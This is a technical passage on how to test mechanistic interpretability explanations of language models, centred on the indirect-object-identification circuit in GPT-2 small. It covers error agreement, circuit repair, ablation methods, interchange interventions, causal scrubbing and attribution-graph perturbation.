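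| Docstring circuit | Ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Manual | Resample | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | Mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | Learned constants | 89.9% | 60.0% |

A circuit can reproduce most of a model's errors. The EAP-IG circuit matches 60% or 69% of them, while guessing at random among the 13 wrong answers would match about 8%. The gap is a poor score on its own because it can shrink when a circuit stops matching the model's right answers. This is mostly why the manual circuit's gap shrinks to about 8 points under resample ablation (second row).

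The remaining tests used six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and subtraction, and the models had up to 8 billion parameters. On the harder science questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The gap can therefore persist even when the model gets many of the examples used to find the circuit wrong.

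In a follow-up on IOI, increasing the weight of errors in the search to half of the total raised average error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Repairing the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues then looked for components missing from the manual circuit that would help it reproduce the model's errors. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one kind of position in the prompt. Their search rewarded error agreement and penalised both extra components and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. They used 42,584 prompts for the search and another 17,416, with different pairs of names, to choose the final version. They then froze the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

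| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Manual, with a constant bias towards S | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Manual, with 63 chosen additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The constant bias controls for the possibility that the manual circuit merely favoured IO too strongly. If that were the only problem, shifting its logits towards S would have recovered most of the errors, but the shift recovered few of them for the same loss of correct agreement. Random additions with a matching structure did somewhat better, with a median error agreement of 29.3% and a maximum of 41.3%, but still did far worse than the chosen additions.

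The repair more than triples the number of nodes in the circuit, and on a further 5,200 prompts the loss of correct agreement was 0.85 points, above the researchers' limit. The repaired circuit's overall agreement is 98.7%, still below the 99.1% for "always answer IO". However, its κ rises from about 0.14 to 0.50.

### How an object word can change the name

The repaired circuit reproduces 137 errors that the manual circuit missed. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which the restored heads produce them.

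The first involves the object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney":

1. Restored heads bring in information from the object word, "bone".
2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the information about Courtney at her second mention.
3. The changed signal makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney", and they copy it.

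To test the last step, the researchers inserted only the changed part of the S-inhibition signal into the manual circuit, at the point where the name movers form their queries. The manual circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

To test the object's role, they kept the prompt unchanged but replaced the information that the added heads read from the object word with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though nobody has identified which property of "bone" matters.

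The second route starts at the position of the right name (the IO position), where five first-layer heads help form the representation that the name movers later use to find that name. In one example where the right answer is "Katie", restoring these heads makes a name mover attend to "Katie" less and a negative name mover attend to it more. Both changes favour the other name, "Vanessa". Restoring only the name movers' keys at the IO position reproduced the wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts, while restoring their keys at all the other positions reproduced it on none.

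The manual circuit includes two of those five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate token heads, but only at S2. The original account assigns them no role at the IO position, where the name first appears.

The three-step rule predicts neither effect. Its second step discards a repeated name whatever the object is, and its third outputs the remaining name whatever that name is. An early hint that the object matters came in 2024, when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the IOI circuit's worst cases. The object in those cases was often a kiss or a necklace, and they suspected that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. Four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball, however, so romantic objects can't explain them all. They also pointed out that nothing in the published account of the heads depends on the object.

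The rule also predicts that two prompts differing only in the object will get the same answer, so the test sheet can include such pairs. Zhang and colleagues swapped information inside the circuit, so their result doesn't show what GPT-2 small does when "snack" replaces "bone" in the prompt, but a tester could easily check.

### What counts as an error

In all these figures, an error means that the model ranked S above IO. The model's most likely next word may be neither name. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, the model gave IO an average probability of only 49%.

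In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used a stricter test, counting GPT-2 small as correct only if the first word it generated was the indirect object's name. Its accuracy on 300 prompts was 79.7%. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in that paper measures only how often the model gave the indirect object's name a higher probability than the other name.

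The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody gave "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%. The paper doesn't list the words the model produced instead. If the model continued "John gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the waiter", that would count as a failure even if it still ranked "Mary" well above "John".

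The definition of an error therefore changes what is being tested. Comparing only the two candidate names tests whether the explanation predicts which one the model favours. Using the whole vocabulary also tests whether it predicts that the model will write a name at all, which the IOI explanation doesn't cover. The wider definition yields many more errors, but a tester should report results under both. Otherwise, a failure to predict that the model will write "the" will look like a failure to explain how it chooses between names.

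Scoring only the two names can also hide a bad mismatch between the circuit and the full model. In one of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's cases, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three were "them", "the" and "Tiffany". The circuit still ranked "Tiffany" above "Sean", so scoring only those names would count this as agreement.

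The keys example also shows that a predictor can anticipate errors without identifying any mechanism. A rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys" and success otherwise would identify 42 of the 61 failures (69%) and 236 of the 239 successes (99%) on the 300 prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had a more technical candidate, an internal feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, which was much more active on failed prompts. Removing it didn't help, as accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Tests of an explanation that predicts errors should therefore compare it with simple rules about words, as well as with the no-explanation baselines for simulators.

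### Are the errors just noise?

One might object that explanations shouldn't have to reproduce these errors. The model makes most of them when it assigns the candidates nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny inaccuracy anywhere in the circuit can change the answer.

Wu and colleagues offer some support for this. They call the variation in faithfulness between prompts "largely benign" and propose a reason why circuits do relatively badly on close calls. When the model's preference weakens, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the minor ones, so the edges left out of the circuit account for a larger share of the total.

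Zhang and colleagues tested the objection by pairing each of the model's errors with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. The margin is the difference in logits between the model's top two candidates. If small margins were the whole explanation, a circuit should predict both outputs in a pair about equally badly.

| Circuit | Correct agreement, all | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched |
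| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual IOI, mean ablation | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| EAP-IG IOI, mean ablation | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Manual docstring, mean ablation | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |

The gaps narrow but remain large. Closeness matters more on some MIB tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges had 80.0% correct agreement overall but 46.7% on the matched prompts, below its error agreement of 54.9%. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes.

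The IOI result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose the omitted heads push the output randomly toward or away from IO on each prompt, while the circuit always favours IO by a wide margin. The full model would come close to a tie only where a large push against IO nearly cancelled the circuit's preference. The circuit would still predict IO whether the full model was narrowly right or narrowly wrong, so it would agree with nearly all the close correct answers and hardly any of the close errors. The comparison therefore shows that something outside the circuit causes the errors, but the cause could still be a mix of unrelated influences.

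The repair is better evidence against a jumble. A small fraction of the possible additions recovered most of the errors on new prompts, while random additions recovered far fewer. A single route was enough for 120 of the 137 traced cases.

The errors also cluster by name. *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi*, a 2024 blog post, reports running GPT-2 small on all 9 million or so prompts that fit the original subject-first templates and word lists. The model gave S a higher logit than the indirect object on 1.348% of them, about 125,000 prompts. Many of these had Lisa as the subject. With Lisa as the subject, the average logit difference was 0.02 when Katie was the indirect object and about 1.8 with other names. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the model gets nearly half of the Lisa and Katie prompts wrong. Prompts pairing Lisa with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay were also error-prone.

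If the errors were random noise, they wouldn't keep involving the same names, so at least on IOI, many of them have causes that an explanation could describe. The objection is stronger for the multiple-choice tasks, where a tester who hasn't matched prompts by margin can easily mistake small-margin errors for signs of a missing mechanism.

### How many errors a test needs

The precision of error agreement depends on the number of errors, not the total number of prompts, and the measure is undefined if the model makes no errors. With 884 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the manual circuit's 15.2% error agreement is about ±2.4 percentage points. Llama made only 56 errors on the subtraction test, so the interval for a rate near 50% is about ±13 points. Zhang and colleagues left out two MIB tasks because the models made only five and seven errors on them.

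To estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 384 errors. At GPT-2 small's error rate, collecting that many takes about 43,000 IOI prompts. A test set of 1,000 prompts would contain about nine errors.

The circuit or simulator doesn't have to process the whole pool. Zhang and colleagues kept all 884 errors, sampled 10,000 of the prompts the model answered correctly, and weighted the results so that overall figures represent the original pool. This selects prompts by the model's answers but keeps its mistakes in the test. If a person or language model makes the predictions, the tester should shuffle the prompts and hide which ones the model got wrong.

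Confidence intervals usually come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the test prompts with replacement many times and recalculating the score each time. The central 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. Two things can make it too narrow:

- **Shared names or templates.** Resampling whole name pairs or templates, instead of single prompts, accounts for this.
- **The circuit search.** Zhang and colleagues' intervals treat each circuit as fixed, so they leave out the variation from running the search again.

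Agreement rates at least avoid the near-zero denominators that make faithfulness ratios unstable. Rai and colleagues measured how much a circuit's faithfulness score changes when only the test prompts change. The score changed by between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points for sequence-completion tasks, but by about 122 points for one variant of another task.

A tester should also choose several circuit sizes before seeing any test results, and evaluate each one. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting correct agreement and error agreement as separate curves, from an empty circuit up to the full model. The curves show whether error agreement lags at every size or only at the published one.

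### Earlier hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already tried to replace informal judgements about circuits with statistical tests. They proposed three strict ones:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to have the higher task score.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
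- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Circuits that researchers built into small transformers behaved as expected. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, and removing about 20% of its edges had little effect on faithfulness. It did much better in a less strict comparison with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

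That comparison is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found heads that matter for the task. But neither it nor the equivalence test checks individual answers. Equivalence depends only on how often the circuit outscores the model, so a circuit could pass while making its mistakes on entirely different prompts from the model.

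## Predicting the effects of ablations and other interventions

Two explanations can predict the same outputs but describe different computations inside the model. On standard IOI prompts, the three-step rule gives the same answers as the rule that picks whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause. But if GPT-2 small used the last-clause rule, it wouldn't need to detect that "John" occurs twice, and ablating the duplicate token heads should do little harm. An explanation that assigns roles to heads therefore has to predict the effects of changing those heads.

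Interventions can be held out, as prompts can. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by replacing one head's output at a time and looking for large drops in the logit difference, so predicting those drops only repeats the discovery. A held-out test might intervene on a new combination of heads, take replacement values from a new kind of prompt, or measure a new effect, such as a change in where a later head attends.

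### What the prediction has to specify

Like any entry on a prediction sheet, a prediction about an intervention needs a component, a token position, a set of prompts, and the direction and rough size of the effect. It also needs:

- the source of the replacement values;
- which later components may react to the change, and which ones the tester holds fixed;
- something that should stay the same.

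A disruptive enough intervention on a head will lower the logit difference whatever the head does, so a drop is weak evidence that the head plays any particular role.

On Wang and colleagues' account, the duplicate token and induction heads pass the S-inhibition heads the position where S first occurred, but not the name. Changing the position should therefore affect the logit difference, while changing only the names should not. They tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. When the position was different in those prompts, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they made the same change to the S-inhibition heads directly. When the prompts had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of that fall.

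They also patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggests that the position signal encodes how far back the earlier "John" is, not its absolute position in the text.

### A formula for the S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads, 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), already predicts the size of an effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the experiments on their own IOI prompts and fitted a new version:

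logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × (position signal) + 0.768 × (name signal).

To invert a signal, changing its value from 1 to −1, the tester runs GPT-2 small on a second prompt and copies the four S-inhibition heads' outputs into the run on the original prompt. If the original is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the choice of second prompt determines which signals change:

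| Second prompt | Inverted | Wang formula | Wang measured | MIB formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "When Mary and John ..., John gave" | Nothing | 3.30 | 3.55 | 2.821 |
| "When John and Mary ..., Mary gave" | Name | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.285 |
| "When John and Mary ..., John gave" | Position | −1.32 | −0.99 | −1.189 |
| "When Mary and John ..., Mary gave" | Both | −3.30 | −3.16 | −2.725 |

All these figures are the logit for IO minus the logit for S, as in the main text of the MIB paper. The paper's appendix describes the reverse subtraction, which can't be right, because the formula gives +2.821 without intervention and GPT-2 small nearly always prefers IO. A tester who followed the appendix's wording would record a correct prediction as a failure.

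The averages test the formula only weakly, because it has three fitted numbers for four conditions, but they can show whether the two effects are additive. In Wang and colleagues' data, inverting the name signal lowers the average by 1.78 and inverting the position signal lowers it by 4.54, so inverting both should lower it from 3.55 to −2.77. They measured −3.16. The error of 0.39 is fairly small against a total change of 6.71, so treating the signals as separate and additive works quite well.

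The paper's own formula has a mean error equal to 7% of the original logit difference across six conditions, two of which use unrelated names. All six measured values are higher than predicted, which suggests that the formula needs a constant term. Adding 0.28 would cut the mean error by nearly two thirds, but the revised formula would need testing on new data.

Predictions for single prompts are much less accurate. Mueller and colleagues report the mean squared error between the formula's logit difference and the model's. Their best method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the heads' outputs carry each signal. Its error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, so a typical prediction was off by about 1.5 logits. That is tolerable for position, since inverting the position signal should change the logit difference by 4.01. But inverting the name signal should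 change it by only 1.54, which is about the size of the typical error.

Some of this error comes from ordinary variation between prompts, because the formula gives 2.821 for every untouched prompt. A useful baseline would be to score the same predictions with the heads left alone. On prompts where the name signal should flip, this baseline would add a squared error of only about 2.4 (1.536²) to the ordinary variation, so an error of 2.08 is hard to interpret without that comparison. For the position signal, it would add about 16, and the formula clearly does better than that.

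Mueller and colleagues also tried assigning each signal to whole heads. They chose heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position (an error of 2.45) and head 8.10 for the name (an error of 2.82). The division isn't clean, since head 7.9, one of the position heads, did just as well for the name on its own (2.80).

The coefficients were fitted to the same kinds of intervention, so the results calibrate the formula more than they test it. The older formula comes closer to a real prediction because its coefficients date from 2022. They give the right signs and order for the refitted averages, with no error above 0.6. The next step would be to freeze one set of coefficients and apply it to new templates.

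### Interchange interventions

Copying a component's value from a run on another input is an interchange intervention. Its advantage over zero ablation is that the component only ever takes values that it really produces. It also allows a direct comparison between a network and an explanation, if the explanation is precise enough to run as a small program. MIB's example is two-digit addition:

1. Write the explanation as a program with named variables. Here one variable, the carry, is 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more.
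2. Say which part of the network holds that variable.
3. Choose a base input, "17 + 25", and a source input, "30 + 47".
4. Run the program on the base input, but set the carry to its value on the source input. The carry goes from 1 to 0, so the program returns 32 instead of 42.
5. Run the network on the base input, but copy the proposed part's activations from the source run. If the network also returns 32, the pair counts as a match.

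The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs that match. The network has to give a particular wrong answer for a pair to match, so random damage won't produce a good score.

With DAS, the carry variable averaged only 54% accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. An early version of the Llama test had looked promising because its source inputs changed only the carry. On those inputs, the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does, so the swapped activations could have held the tens digit instead of the carry. The apparent success disappeared when the researchers used random source inputs.

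Source inputs therefore need to be chosen as carefully as test prompts. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the position of the right answer and its letter usually go together. To separate them, the tester picks a source question that has its answer in a different position and uses different letters. Swapping in the source's answer position should then make the model output the base question's letter at that position, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it output that letter. With DAS interventions, Gemma-2 2B's outputs matched these predictions 77% of the time for position and 95% for the letter, averaged over layers and kinds of source question.

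Some matches don't support the explanation being tested. Replacing the entire residual stream at the final token after the last layer always transfers the source's answer, because the model computes its output from that vector. DAS trains its directions to maximise matches, so only pairs outside its training data can test them. MIB drops every pair in which the model answers either question wrongly, so its scores don't cover the model's mistakes.

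Geiger (2025) describes interchange interventions, ablation-based circuit analysis and causal scrubbing in one mathematical framework. In each case the researcher asks whether a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more complicated one.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test usually changes one variable to check whether the output changes as predicted. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues (2022) instead make every replacement that the explanation implies is harmless, all at once, and check whether the behaviour persists.

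Suppose an explanation of the IOI circuit says that the duplicate token heads pass on the position of S1 and nothing else. Their output at the second "John" should then be interchangeable with their output at the second "Oscar" in "When Diana and Oscar went to the store, Oscar gave a drink to". The full procedure applies this reasoning to every part of the model:

1. Draw the explanation as a graph of steps, and match each step to a part of the model.
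2. Pick a reference input at random.
3. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it and matters according to the explanation, pick a random input on which the matching step has the same value as on the reference input.
4. For the parts that don't matter according to the explanation, take the activations from an unrelated random input.
5. Do the same for whatever feeds into each important part, and continue back to the start of the model.
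6. Run the model on this mixture, measure the behaviour, and average over many reference inputs.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the third step with a model that takes a list of numbers. If one part only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) can replace its activation on (8, 0, 4). The replacement could not come from an input beginning with 2.

For a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, they score the result as

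performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the right answers are shuffled. A perfect score is 100%.

Their explanation had three parts. The first specified which heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and which head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The other two described how those heads get their information. The first part scored 88% when combined with one of these, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. The full explanation was therefore wrong or incomplete somewhere, although all its parts had looked reasonable. The researchers also used the method to improve a simple account of induction heads that had left out much of the mechanism.

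The score tends to fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements. The complete bracket explanation could combine activations from 51 inputs in a single run. The least specific explanation, in which every detail of the model matters, permits no replacements and scores 100%. Scores are therefore comparable only between similarly specific explanations.

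False explanations can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one a component detects. Leaving out a component that hurts performance can also raise an explanation's score, and this gain can hide a gap elsewhere in the explanation. For example, the negative name movers lower the right answer's logit on standard IOI prompts, so the test can scrub away their effect if an explanation treats them as irrelevant.

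One of the co-authors later reviewed the work and was pessimistic about the whole enterprise. The team had got mediocre results applying the method to IOI, and results like these were part of why it stopped working on interpretability. The co-author doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and suspected that researchers avoided the test partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that published explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well. Both can be right, since those models do one simple task and GPT-2 small does many.

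### Swapping heads that share a role

If two heads have the same role, exchanging them should make little difference. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues turn this into a test that needs no written answer key. They swap two sets of weights separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

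½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change after each swap. It is zero if they don't change at all. The researchers averaged over 40 prompts for each task.

They then scored each grouping of heads with a silhouette score. For one head, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the head is easier to swap within its group than outside it. The table gives the average score over all heads in a circuit for random groupings, the groupings in the original papers, and those from the agent based on Claude Opus 4.1.

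| Task | Random | Human experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups score much better than random ones, so they capture something real about the heads. But 0.21 is a modest score, and for coloured objects the experts' groups score barely above zero. The agent's best runs beat the experts on three tasks, though these are the best of 15 groupings and some of them will have scored well by chance.

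This test can support the claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 belong in the same group. It can't show that they move names, because its result, like a faithfulness score, doesn't depend on their label. Two heads that do almost nothing would also look interchangeable. A swap between layers could fail even if the heads have the same role, because they may need information in different forms. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

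### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all of the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the obvious prediction was that this would ruin the model's performance.

Several other heads that normally contribute little had begun to push the output towards IO. The negative name movers pushed against it less, and head 10.7 even started to favour it. Wang and colleagues guessed that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may encourage it to develop backup components. They didn't establish the cause or how the compensation works.

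A prediction about removing a head is therefore ambiguous unless the tester specifies whether the rest of the model can change in response. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when the tester changes a head's contribution but holds all other heads at their original values. The *total effect* also includes the resulting changes in later heads. The name movers have a large direct effect but, as a group, a small total effect, so someone who measured only the total effect could easily conclude that they don't matter.

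The backup heads also vary more than their label implies. Wang and colleagues included the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the name movers were removed and didn't already belong to another class. Four behave much like name movers, and "takes over the copying" is a fair description of only these four. Of the rest, two attend equally to IO and S and copy both, and two attend mainly to S.

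The researchers defined the backup heads by their response to losing all three name movers, so that response can't also test the explanation. One could instead predict which backup heads will respond to removing head 9.9 alone, and by how much.

### When the ablation method changes the result

Even with the heads and prompts settled, Miller and colleagues found that the measured effect depends on choices that papers often treat as technical details. They list six:

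- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, the edges between them, or whole paths;
- the replacement value;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

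The figure of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from mean-ablating nodes at particular token positions. But Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges. Ablating only nodes leaves some connections intact that aren't in the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the isolated circuit's logit difference rose to nearly 150% of the full model's. Using values from individual three-name prompts instead of their mean gave lower scores, and so did ablating at every position. They recommend that testers ablate edges if the explanation specifies edges, and ablate by position if it specifies positions. (S2 Hacking shows that position-specific ablation has a danger of its own.)

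The percentage recovered also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second. Neither average shows how badly the circuit can fit single prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Prompts with the subject first also scored consistently higher than those with the indirect object first.

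A good explanation can predict some of these differences. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far. It was compiled directly from a program, so they knew how it worked. One edge carries the input to an attention head, which uses only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another input should have no effect. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information and should make the output worse. We can predict both results if we know that the edge carries only position information, but not if we know only that it matters.

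Mean ablation and resampling (using a value from one other input) can differ for a similar reason. If a model has to name an athlete's sport from three options, mean ablation can remove the relevant information and leave accuracy at chance, 33%. Resampling can insert information about a different sport and reduce accuracy to zero. The tester should therefore write down which result the explanation implies.

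### Perturbing attribution graphs

Every edge in an attribution graph carries a numerical prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced these graphs to trace how a model produces one output on one prompt. Most of the nodes are features, patterns of activation that tend to have a recognisable meaning. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", one path runs from the word "Digital" through features that promote its first letter, D.

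To build a graph, the researchers train a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Swapping it in gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of a set of prompts. For each prompt under study, the researchers then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The weight of an edge is

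(activation of the source feature) × (weight from source to target),

and the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. If a tester switches off the source feature, the target's input should fall by the weight of the edge, plus any effect through other features.

After the corrections, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. They call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness". They found the results "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations.

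Freezing attention limits what these graphs can predict. They trace the information that heads move but don't show why the heads attend where they do. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing attention. IOI would be particularly hard because the S-inhibition heads act by redirecting the name movers' attention. A graph could show "Mary" reaching the output while missing the mechanism that selects "Mary" over "John". Perturbing the duplicate signal in the real model should then have a large effect that no edge in the graph represents.

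*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a larger numerical test, using graphs that trace influence between turns of a conversation. The researchers built graphs from three kinds of features for 300 held-out conversations of two, four or six turns. They perturbed the source of each graph's 40 strongest edges between layers, a total of 36,000 interventions. The direction of the effect matched the sign of the edge nearly every time, and in at least 95% of cases for any single graph. Effect sizes also correlated with edge weights, but less strongly in longer conversations, probably because the weights describe each feature's effect in isolation and more features interact as the text gets longer.

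The agreement on direction is impressive only if the edges include many of each sign. If nearly all strong edges are positive, a rule that always predicts an increase would do nearly as well. Testing only the strongest edges also does not show whether the graphs miss important connections. A tester could check this by choosing pairs of features with an edge weight near zero, perturbing one feature, and predicting no effect on the other.

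A strong perturbation also needs a control for general damage. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by concept, then intervenes by multiplying source features by −2 and target features by 20 by default. The control applies the same treatment to the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside all the concept groups. If the random features change the answer as much as those labelled with the relevant concept, the intervention does not support the label.

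## Testing the explanation on naturally occurring text

Nearly all the IOI prompts described so far were written by researchers or generated from templates. They contain two names, one of them repeated, a final "to" and little else. GPT-2 small was trained on web pages, where a passage about John and Mary may also contain surnames, pronouns, quotation marks and a third person. An explanation that works on the templates may fail on such passages or cover only a small part of what the heads do there.

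### A procedure for corpus text

1. Write the explanation's scope as a filter, which is a list of conditions that a program or a reader can check by looking at the text alone.
2. Run the filter on a corpus without looking at the circuit or at the model's outputs.
3. Sample the matches at random, taking at most one passage per document, and have someone remove the false matches.
4. Write down a prediction for each passage, covering both the output and the heads.
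5. Run the model and compare the score with the baselines.
6. Start again from the components. Rank passages from the whole corpus by how much each component affects the output, sample from every part of the ranking, and check whether the explanation predicts anything there.

The second step rules out choosing passages because the name movers attend strongly to a name in them. A sample chosen that way can't include passages where the explanation wrongly predicts strong attention.

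The sixth step identifies what the heads do that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the name mover heads have large effects on thousands of passages, but only a handful of those contain an indirect object. The explanation could be right about every passage in its scope and still describe the heads poorly.

### A corpus filter for IOI

OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of the web pages that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on. A filter for the IOI explanation could keep a passage if:

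- it contains exactly two different first names from a fixed list, each a single token;
- one name occurs twice and the other once;
- the repeated name is the subject of the last clause, with a verb such as "gave", "handed" or "sent";
- the clause reaches the word "to", where the tester cuts the text.

A person then has to read the matches, because the program will accept false ones, such as "Paris" the city, two different people called John, and "John Lewis" the shop.

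The most damaging mistake would be to keep only passages in which the writer's next word was the name the rule predicts, because this selects passages by their answers. Suppose GPT-2 small gives that name the higher logit on 97% of the passages that continue this way and on 80% of the others, and that only a quarter continue this way. The tester would report 97% when the true rate is about 84%. It is better to discard everything after "to" and compare the logits of the two names for every passage. The tester should also record how often the model's top prediction is neither name.

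Other selection effects are harder to avoid. Writers usually replace a repeated name with a pronoun, so passages that repeat "John" in full are unusual. They may come disproportionately from children's stories, or from news reports with several people whom "he" could refer to. The filter also misses passages that use the wording "gave Mary a drink". Requiring single-token names favours common English names. Limiting passage length removes cases where the two mentions of "John" are far apart, and the templates hardly test those cases either. The test is still valid, but passing it supports the explanation only on passages that the filter can find.

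Some passages just outside the filter are worth testing separately. In "John was late, so when John arrived, Mary handed a ticket to", the three-step rule discards the repeated name, "John", and predicts "Mary", even though Mary is handing the ticket to John. The prediction sheet excludes this case, but the duplicate token heads should still detect the repeated "John", so the tester can check what the S-inhibition heads do with that information.

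As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of the whole IOI explanation on corpus sentences. The available evidence comes from studies of single heads and of other circuits.

### A "previous-token" head that mostly looks elsewhere

Tigges and colleagues (2024) labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, like two of the heads in the IOI circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues had their agent examine that head, and its experiments didn't consistently show attention to the previous token. They then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

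The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true share is probably no more than half. The share is still far higher than we would expect from a head with no preference for the previous token. The label describes a real tendency, but predictions of where the head attends based on it would be wrong more often than right.

Another head in the same model fits the label "previous-token head" much better. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measured each head's attention to the previous token on synthetic sequences, and head 3.2 stood out with a score more than 80,000 times the baseline for other positions. This score and the 42% aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the label covers heads that behave very differently. A prediction sheet could replace the label with "the previous token gets the most attention in at least 90% of cases".

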